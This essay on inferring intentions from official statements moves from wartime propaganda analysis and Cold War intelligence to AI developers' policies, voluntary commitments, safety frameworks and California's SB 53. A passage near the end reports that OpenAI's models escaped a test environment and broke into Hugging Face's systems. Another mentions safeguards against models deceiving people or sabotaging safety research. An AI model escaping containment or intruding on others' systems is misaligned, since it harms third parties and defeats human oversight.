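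Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first was that they look at its military strength, and the second that they look at costly actions such as invasions and treaties. Her own theory was that they pay selective attention, and that leaders trust vivid personal impressions and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best. In each case she checked whether assessments changed when the relevant evidence changed, and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason.

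Selective attention best explained how leaders judged their adversaries. Neville Chamberlain and other British decision-makers repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Leaders also paid close attention to an adversary's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev were critical in changing his view of the Soviet Union, although costly Soviet actions also contributed.

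The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff used the growth of the German army to estimate that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates of the Soviet Union were partly circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future forces and then inferred intentions from those projections.

Officials often kept disagreeing about an adversary's intentions even after it took actions that involved risk or sacrifice. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's beliefs, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Gorbachev's concessions never reassured Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary.

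Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge who was right. Later events suggest neither approach was reliable. Hitler's assurances were worthless, and war came more than two years before the date in the British estimate. Strong suspicion had a mixed record too. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, correctly read early German actions as hostile, but Weinberger's similar reading of Gorbachev looks wrong in hindsight.

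The finding about intelligence services is weakest for Britain, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff may have counted weapons simply because that was their job. The study also covered only observers from Western democracies. Still, AI forecasters are probably prone to the same biases. Someone who has met a company's chief executive may give that meeting too much weight, and someone who tracks data centres may try to infer every intention from them.

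### NATO's war plans in East German hands

Most observers have to infer an adversary's plans, but spies for East Germany's security service, the Stasi, stole NATO war plans, including the 1981 plan of the US Army's V Corps in West Germany. In its preface to the V Corps plan, the Stasi recognised that NATO's concept was defensive. Until 1987, the Warsaw Pact, by contrast, planned for a breakthrough to the Rhine.

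NATO's war plans didn't reassure the East German and Soviet leaders who received the Stasi's reports on them. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003), they knew that NATO's strategy was defensive but acted, "even among themselves", as if it were cover for a surprise nuclear strike. From 1981 to 1989 the Stasi and the KGB worked on Project RYaN, a joint system for detecting signs of such a strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, documents the project with translated files.

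Historians disagree about how frightened these leaders were. In the Wilson Center's account, their suspicion peaked during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, but was not strong enough for Moscow to prepare a preemptive strike. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack, and that RYaN was then little more than a research project. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the head of the Stasi that Washington was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

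Andropov said this in private, so it probably wasn't propaganda, but he said it more than two years before the exercise. TWZ's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* describes orders for one squadron in each Soviet fighter-bomber regiment to load nuclear bombs. Those orders show that air force commanders took precautions, but they are weaker evidence of what the political leaders believed. The safest conclusion is that the stolen plans did not stop Eastern governments from preparing for a first strike, whether or not they expected one.

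Their caution was somewhat reasonable, because a reader could have believed all of the V Corps plan and still worried about a first strike. The president, not V Corps, would have decided whether to launch American missiles at the Soviet Union, under a separate war plan that had included a preemptive option since 1961.

An authentic plan should change a reader's mind less if the reader thinks an aggressor would be likely to have a similar one. Suppose an Eastern analyst thinks NATO is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and that a peaceful NATO would have defensive plans for its ground forces 95% of the time. If the analyst thinks an aggressive NATO would have such plans only 20% of the time, seeing them should raise the probability that NATO is peaceful from 50% to 83%. But an aggressive NATO might also write defensive plans, as cover or to meet a counterattack. If the analyst puts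 the chance of that at 80%, the same plans should raise the probability only to 54%.

The two estimates differ in the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if NATO is peaceful than if it isn't. The ratio is almost 5 for the first and about 1.2 for the second. A leaked safety plan from an AI company would raise the same difficulty. Readers who think a careless company would also write one, to satisfy its lawyers, should learn little from it.

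### Testing an AI policy

Four questions help to decide how much weight an AI policy deserves before looking at the company's record.

- Who can punish a breach? It could be customers, investors, a court or the company's own staff. The answer can change while the wording stays the same, as it did when California's 2025 disclosure law allowed the state to seek penalties from large developers that don't follow their published frameworks.
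- Would anyone see a breach? *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from statements that listeners can verify to statements about which a speaker can lie freely. A promise to publish a report by June is near the verifiable end. A promise about how a company divides its computing power internally is near the other.
- What does it cost to keep the promise? The higher the cost, the stronger the temptation to break it, and competition can raise the cost later. That is a particular problem for commitments to pause development, like the one Anthropic later dropped.
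- Which audience does it address? A company may want investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are manageable. A statement that is unwelcome to the audience it addresses usually deserves more belief than one that pleases it.

In July 2023 the first three answers would have been reasons to doubt OpenAI's compute pledge, even for someone sure the company meant it. No outsider could enforce the pledge or see whether the company was keeping it, and keeping it would be expensive. The audience made the pledge slightly more credible, because OpenAI was using the announcement partly to recruit researchers, who would find out after joining whether the compute was there.

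## Reading changes in official wording

An outsider who has many statements from the same speaker can compare them and look for words that appear, disappear or come back. American analysts did this with German radio during the Second World War. They worked for the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service, which the Federal Communications Commission had set up in 1941 to monitor foreign stations. Captured German records later made it possible to check their work.

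In his 1959 book *Propaganda Analysis*, Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, compared the analysts' inferences with German documents, mainly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He concluded that 81% of the inferences were accurate. The figure comes from *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo by a methods specialist at the monitoring service, which by then belonged to the CIA.

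### From a broadcast back to a plan

In George's model, leaders assess their situation, form estimates and expectations, and settle on a policy. Propagandists then decide what the audience should believe, choose their techniques and write the broadcast. The analysts had only the broadcast, so they worked backward. They noted what was unusual about its content, asked what propaganda goal would explain it, and then asked what situation, expectations or plans would give the leaders that goal.

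Harold Graves, the service's senior administrator, explained this to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. Asked who won, the boy says his opponent didn't fight fair, and his parents know that he lost. Graves said that when German radio broadcast atrocity stories, the military situation was possibly going badly for Germany. The stories were probably meant to distract listeners from the front, likely because Germany had suffered a defeat.

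According to the memo, the congressmen would understand the example of the boy but might not accept the conclusion about Germany. They knew how boys talk about fights they have lost. To convince them about Germany, Graves would have needed to cite earlier occasions when German media had used atrocity stories to cover losses.

British analysts used German propaganda to estimate when Germany would use its V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets later fired at London. A damaged copy of a CIA review, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, preserves part of their reasoning. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in their own country's strength, so the promises of retaliation in 1943 probably referred to a real weapon. They also assumed that Goebbels would promise it no more than three months ahead, because the public would lose patience,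 and this gave them a rough date for the retaliation.

Germany's leaders had hoped to begin the attacks that winter, but Allied bombing and technical trouble delayed the first flying bombs, which didn't reach England until June 1944. The analysts had read the leaders' expectations fairly well, but anyone who used their conclusion to predict when the attack would come would have been wrong by months.

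Hans Speier, a refugee scholar who headed the German section, also required the analysts to separate commentary by the speaker's level of authority. A new phrase from a minister could reflect a decision, while the same phrase from a minor commentator might only be that person's choice of words.

### What the 81% covers

George had been one of the wartime analysts, so he was evaluating his own group's work. The captured documents limited how generous he could be, but he still had to decide whether vague inferences counted as accurate. Goebbels's diaries are also much better evidence of propaganda goals, which he set, than of military plans, which he mostly did not set.

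The score covers only the inferences that George could check against the historical record. The analysts also chose which inferences to make, and they avoided regular predictions for fear of misleading decision makers. Someone who speaks only when the evidence seems good will naturally have a better record than someone who has to answer every question. George's account of the method has a similar bias. He tried to reconstruct the methods of inference that had worked, according to the abstract of his earlier article, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), but analysts may have used the same methods when they were wrong.

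A single percentage also combines inferences that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose that 70 out of 100 inferences were about the leaders' mood or expectations and 90% of those were right, while 30 were about coming actions and 60% of those were right. Overall accuracy would be 81% (63 plus 18 correct inferences), but a forecaster who wanted to know about an attack would be relying on a method that was right only 60% of the time. These proportions are invented, but the two kinds of inference did differ in difficulty.

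The service's first analytic report came out on 6 December 1941. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the analysts wrote that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making "no peace appeals". Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts were right about the mood, and they had noticed the missing appeals by comparing the broadcasts with older ones. But readers could not have learned from the report where or when Japan would strike, or even that an attack was imminent.

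Leaders can also decide not to prepare the public, since preparation might warn the enemy, a possibility George discussed at some length. He also pointed out that inferences about an action's objectives are useful to policymakers after the action has begun, though this is a smaller benefit than predicting it.

The analysts' findings also depended on what they had been told to look for. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, the British analysts knew to watch for signs that Germany feared an invasion there. The Americans had no such briefing and kept looking for signs that Germany feared a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

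The 81% applies only to Germany, and in 1988 nobody had published a comparable study of the service's wartime work on other countries. The method rested on the assumption that leaders controlled the media and used them to advance their policies, so an unexpected phrase was unlikely to be an editor's whim. By 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev was allowing Soviet newspapers to disagree with one another, and the memo's author wanted to work out new rules for reading them. An AI company's official policy page is closer to the earlier Soviet press, because lawyers and executives approve it, while its employees' social media posts are closer to the press under Gorbachev.

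### 496 serious warnings

The Chinese Foreign Ministry began issuing numbered "serious warnings" about American intrusions in 1958 and had issued 496 by 1971. According to the CIA memo, an analyst could safely assume that no retaliation would follow the 496th, because none had followed the previous 495.

Chinese forces did shoot down several American aircraft in or near Chinese airspace during those years, including an F-104 fighter near Hainan in September 1965. But the warnings did not predict these incidents, and China never used the intrusions as grounds for a wider attack on American forces.

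In December 1978 Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threatening statements that China had not used since its 1962 war with India. The monitoring service found this by checking its files. Chinese troops invaded Vietnam about two months later.

A reader without the files would have had little reason to treat the two sets of warnings differently. China used "serious warning" so often in quiet times that, although the phrase sounds alarming, its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The wording of December 1978 had a much higher ratio because China had not used it for 16 years.

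Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of the difference. It estimates the chance of an event by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

| Wording | Earlier uses | Followed by an attack | Estimated chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered "serious warning" | 495 | 0 | 1 in 497, or 0.2% |
| Statements last used in 1962 | 1 | 1 | 2 in 3, or 67% |

The second estimate mostly reflects how little evidence one case provides. Its formula starts from even odds, which is far too high for a war, and counts all of 1962 as one use. The first estimate is more reliable, although the 495 warnings were about similar flights and so are not 495 independent tests.

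The memo's Vietnam example was also chosen after the event, in a paper arguing for the method. In early 1979 analysts had plenty of other evidence. Vietnam had invaded Cambodia, a Chinese ally, Chinese troops were gathering near the border, and Deng Xiaoping told President Carter in January that China intended to punish Vietnam. The old phrases were a reason to take that evidence seriously, but on their own they would probably have justified concern, not a confident forecast.

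*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, is a more systematic study, published by the US National Defense University. It traces Chinese threats through crises from the Korean War onwards and describes a fairly stable sequence, in which the wording hardens and more authoritative institutions issue the warnings as the crisis gets worse. This helps an analyst place a new statement in the sequence. But a study of known crises can't establish how often the same wording is used and no action follows, which an analyst would need to know to calculate a hit rate.

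One of the best-known phrases in Chinese official warnings is usually translated as "don't say we didn't warn you". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it shortly before China's wars with India and Vietnam. The paper also used it in May 2019, during China's trade dispute with the United States, in a commentary suggesting that China might restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. China did not cut off exports that year. The phrase had become famous by then, so an editor could use it to frighten foreign readers who had looked up its history. Jervis's indices can be manipulated in the same way once the sender knows that observers rely on them.

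### Letting a computer read the newspaper

The wartime analysts tried coding and counting phrases but stopped because it was too slow for weekly deadlines. Computers have removed that obstacle. In 2018 the economists Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong used machine learning on the full text of the *People's Daily* to build the Policy Change Index for China, which starts in 1951.

They trained a model on five years of articles to identify which ones the editors had put on the front page, then tested it on articles from the following quarter. The model doesn't need a definition of policy to do this. If it does about as well on the new articles as on the old ones, the editors' priorities have probably stayed the same. If it does much worse, the editors have started to promote different subjects, and the index rises. A person can then read the articles the model misclassified to see which subjects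 gained or lost importance.

Chan and Zhong compared the index with known turning points, such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978, and presented it as a leading indicator of policy change. The comparison is encouraging, since the newspaper is partly meant to prepare officials for new policies. But it is a weaker test than George's, because he started with inferences that analysts had written down before they knew the outcome, whereas Chan and Zhong already knew Chinese history when they interpreted the peaks. Calculating a hit rate would also require counting the peaks that no policy change followed and the policy changes that no peak preceded.

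AI companies publish too little official text for this approach to work well. A usage policy may be a few pages long and change a few times a year, so comparing the old and new versions directly is easier and more reliable.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The version it published that day still banned using its services to develop or use weapons, but dropped the reference to the military. OpenAI described the new version as clearer and more readable. The news site *The Intercept* reported the deletion on 12 January.

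In August 2023, before the deletion, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, named OpenAI as one of the companies supporting its competition to build AI tools that find and fix software flaws. Less than a week after the deletion, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said at Davos that the company was working with the Defense Department on cybersecurity software. She said many people had thought the blanket ban ruled out such uses.

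OpenAI later made larger commitments. In December 2024, almost 11 months after the deletion, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against drones. In June 2025, 17 months after the deletion, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes to be used in both "warfighting" and administration.

OpenAI deleted the words after it had decided to do the cybersecurity work, which brought the text into line with that decision. The deletion came well before the Anduril partnership was announced, but it isn't publicly known when OpenAI decided to seek that kind of work. An analyst using George's method would have asked what goal explained the deletion. Making the policy "more readable" was a poor explanation, because "military and warfare" was among the easiest parts of the old text to understand. A much better explanation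 was that OpenAI had, or expected to have, military customers who would otherwise be breaking its rules.

This makes a usage policy unusually informative. It is an instruction to customers and to the staff who approve accounts as well as a public statement, so a company that wants to sell to an army has a practical reason to change it. The remaining ban on weapons was less informative. A reader who took it literally in January 2024 would probably not have expected a partnership with Anduril, but OpenAI said the work was defensive and consistent with its policies.

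### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google also said at the time that it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In December 2022, it became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

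On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

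In July 2025, five months after Google deleted its 2018 pledge, the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for about three million military and civilian staff. Neither was publicly described as weapons work, and the pledge would arguably have permitted both. The public record therefore shows that Google's military business grew soon after the deletion, but not that Google began the weapons work it had pledged to avoid. Google had decided to sell to the military years earlier, and it is unclear whether it already had a weapons project in mind when it removed the pledge.

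| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | January 2024 | February 2025 |
| Military work before it | DARPA cybersecurity competition, 2023 | Pentagon cloud contract, 2022 |
| First major military deal after it | Anduril partnership, 11 months | Defense Department AI contract, 5 months |
| Did that deal need the deletion? | Probably | Probably not |

Deleting a popular promise brings bad press and angers some employees, so it suggests that a company wants more freedom. It is generally better evidence of what the company wants than an added sentence about responsibility. But a company may want an option without planning to use it. After the Google deletion, it was sensible to forecast that Google would do more military work within a year, while a forecast that it would build a weapon in that time would have needed other evidence.

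Even the first forecast depended less on the deletion than it might seem. The Defense Department was trying to bring in all the leading American developers. In the same month that it awarded Google a contract, it offered one with the same maximum value to xAI, which had never made a comparable pledge. An outsider who ignored both companies' policies and followed only the department's plans for buying AI would have made much the same prediction.

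The two deletions followed by military contracts are also an unrepresentative sample, because journalists chose them for their striking subject. To estimate a base rate, a forecaster would have to save every version of every developer's policies, including Anthropic's safety framework, and record a prediction for each substantive change before knowing what came next. Many of those changes would probably resemble China's numbered warnings.

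## How many published commitments AI developers have kept

The rate at which AI developers keep their commitments is easier to estimate when many companies have made the same promises, in the same words, at about the same time. The Biden White House obtained such promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

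### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Its three indicators were whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights.

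The researchers counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, then discussed their disagreements with the other two. They had disagreed on 117, mostly because the commitments were vague. Their 76% agreement is decent, since random guessing would have produced about 50%, but the scores still depended a lot on judgement. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

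The average score was just above half. The exact figure varies between versions of the paper, but not by enough to matter for a forecast. The abstract on the journal's website gives 52%, a preprint gives 53%, and the abstract of the published paper gives 54%. The published paper's results section gives 53.3%, although the company scores listed there average 52.5%.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time to meet its commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The 74% average is therefore the better starting point for forecasting what OpenAI or Google will do.

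Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in the abstract of the published version and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure fits their other numbers better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of three possible points, and if Amazon and Google each got one, the 16 companies together got 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%.

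### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it published nothing on the subject. Companies also have good reason to withhold some details, since describing how they guard their model weights could help a thief.

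Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies protected their weights well, and a third of those published evidence of it. Only four companies, or 25%, would get credit in the study, when 75% deserved it. Most of the zeros on security should instead be coded "impossible to tell from outside".

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking (marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can identify them), but half of them didn't make models that produce images or audio, so they had nothing to mark. All 16 also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

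The scope of the commitments also makes them hard to score. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Read literally, these terms left the commitments untested at any company that never built such a model. The researchers scored each company's main model anyway, which was probably the only practical choice.

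It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The companies that signed first scored higher on average, and the researchers suspect their business practices already fitted the commitments better. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company will do something costly because it promised to.

### Safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The next large set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

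*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by METR, a group that tests AI models, covers 20 signatories. Twelve had published a framework and six had not. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 companies (63%) had published a framework.

Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were the original signatories with nothing on METR's list, so all four missed the deadline. IBM and Samsung missed it too, unless their substitutes count. xAI released a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish one until August. So between four and seven of the 16 signatories published late or not at all, depending on whether the substitutes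 and xAI's draft count.

The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and they probably would not have published so close together without a deadline.

Most of the frameworks promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding, because aviation has had decades to develop its rules, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

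Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They scored only what the companies had written, so a company's actual practices could be better or worse than its score suggests.

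### Reports that came after the model

One of the White House commitments was to publish a report with each significant new model, covering the model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Companies usually do this in a system card or a shorter model card. This commitment is easy to check because the launch and the report both have dates.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and to free users within days. It published a model card on 16 April, after 22 days of public use. Google had called the release experimental and said the card would come when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so the card was early by Google's standard. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

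Other developers have had similar disputes. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later.

The disagreement in these cases was mostly about whether the promise applied. Google decided what counted as a full release, and OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model. A forecast that the report would appear on launch day would have been wrong for all three models. A forecast that allowed two months would have been right for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 but wrong for GPT-4.1. These are the launches that drew complaints, so they can't show how often reports are late.

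### Grading the companies

The studies of the White House and Seoul promises each cover a single point in time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a scorecard called the *AI Safety Index* about twice a year, so readers can follow changes. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

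| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Framework promised in Seoul | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | Not published | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft by the deadline, final version six months late | F |
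| Mistral | Did not sign | Not on METR's list | F |

Alibaba Cloud got a D- and DeepSeek an F, but neither had signed either set of commitments.

The sources broadly agree on which companies are ahead, but they all rely heavily on the same company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Google DeepMind made a related objection, saying its safety work went well beyond what the July 2025 edition of the institute's index captured.

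The index also measures things other than whether companies keep their promises, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

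### When the frameworks became binding

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

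SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its framework contains, and the company can change it later. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This should make it easier for outsiders to tell a revised promise from a broken one, which was difficult with many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined.

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis than California's rules on what a developer's framework contains. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining these developers in August 2026. Outsiders may see less of this process than of California's, because the framework goes to a regulator.

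The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

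OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the text was ambiguous (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The company therefore interpreted the condition, designed the tests for it and judged the results itself.

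In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company said it would assign each new model a tier in every category. But the system cards for its major releases from June to September, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations in 2026.

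OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute is about disclosure rather than testing.

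On the public evidence, the promise about risk tiers can reasonably be coded as "broken", at least provisionally, while the GPT-5.3-Codex case is closer to "impossible to tell from outside". Having two documents should also concern forecasters. If OpenAI's staff work from the Preparedness Framework and the company wrote the other, legally binding document for regulators, the binding one may be the poorer guide to what they do, just as Nixon's speeches were a poor guide to the nuclear war plan.

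No enforcement action over these allegations was publicly known by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The law also gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far, a watchdog has done much of the checking by reading system cards.

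The law's incident-reporting requirement also has gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

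*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before governments settle on stricter rules. It notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, and says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate what companies tell it. The law has probably made large developers' frameworks somewhat better predictors of their conduct, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in the next version.

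### Which promises companies kept

The White House study offers the best comparison between kinds of promise, because the same researchers applied the same rules to all 16 companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with adequate public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 of 16 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 of 16 |
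| Test for every listed kind of risk | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Give its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

AI developers have kept their commitments to publish information far better than their other commitments. Similarly, in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their highest grade for information sharing. But a report on what a model can do also works much like an advertisement, so most companies would have written one anyway.

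The record on testing is more mixed. The three leading developers test their models, and each got a C+ for risk assessment in the index. But in the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests for all the dangers on the list, which ranged from biological weapons to effects on society. A promise to test is therefore a good reason to expect some testing, but not to expect tests for a particular danger.

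Companies scored poorly on outside access, averaging 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their systems. Eight scored zero. These zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than the zeros on security, because a reward scheme can't attract reports unless people know about it, so a company that had one would have had good reason to publish it.

The true rate for security commitments could be much higher than the published one. Spending commitments are even harder to assess, because companies rarely give a figure or publish their internal budgets. OpenAI's compute pledge did include a figure, but outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources to judge whether the company kept it.

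## AI commitments that became costly to keep

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest safety framework among the leading developers, and Anthropic has replaced its text eight times. The first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when models were mostly chatbots, but by 2026 keeping it could have meant pausing development while OpenAI and Google continued.

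The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place before going further. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, even though those levels were likely to be the most demanding.

The policy also had exceptions from the start. The 2023 text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote to version 2.0. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe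 without adequate safeguards.

### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few shortfalls. Its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic published these findings, which is some evidence of good faith, since outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. But it also responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between tests to six months.

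In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

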